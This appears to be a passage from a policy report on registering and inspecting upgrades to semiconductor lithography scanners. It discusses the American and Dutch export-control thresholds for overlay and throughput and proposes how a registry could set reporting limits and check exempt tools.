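A tool can also cross a limit after its owner has declared it exempt. The December 2024 version of 3B993 covers parts that raise a listed scanner's output by more than 1 percent, and the current American rules cover software that does the same. The Dutch list covers equipment that raises output by at least 1 percent.

The American entry 3B001.f.6 covers parts that improve an immersion scanner's resolution *and* bring its overlay to 1.5 nanometres or less. Read literally, it would not cover a kit that improved overlay alone. Resolution here depends only on wavelength and aperture, which upgrades rarely change. A registry should treat either improvement as a change to report.

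A 1 percent threshold makes sense for export licences but would produce too many reports for a registry, since a scanner's speed varies by more than that with the dose and the number of fields. Reporting a change of 10 percent or more would be enough if owners measured it from the baseline. If they measured it from the previous upgrade, 15 upgrades of 5 percent each could double a machine's output without being reported.

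Exempt tools would need a different rule, because a small change to one could matter a great deal. Their owners should have to report in advance any work meant to bring overlay below 10 nanometres or raise the site's combined speed above its limit. Suppliers could confirm some upgrades, but Fedasiuk and Torres cite reports that Chinese engineers have built their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines. Inspectors would have to check upgrades like those by repeating the test exposures, and they should do so more often at sites close to their limit.
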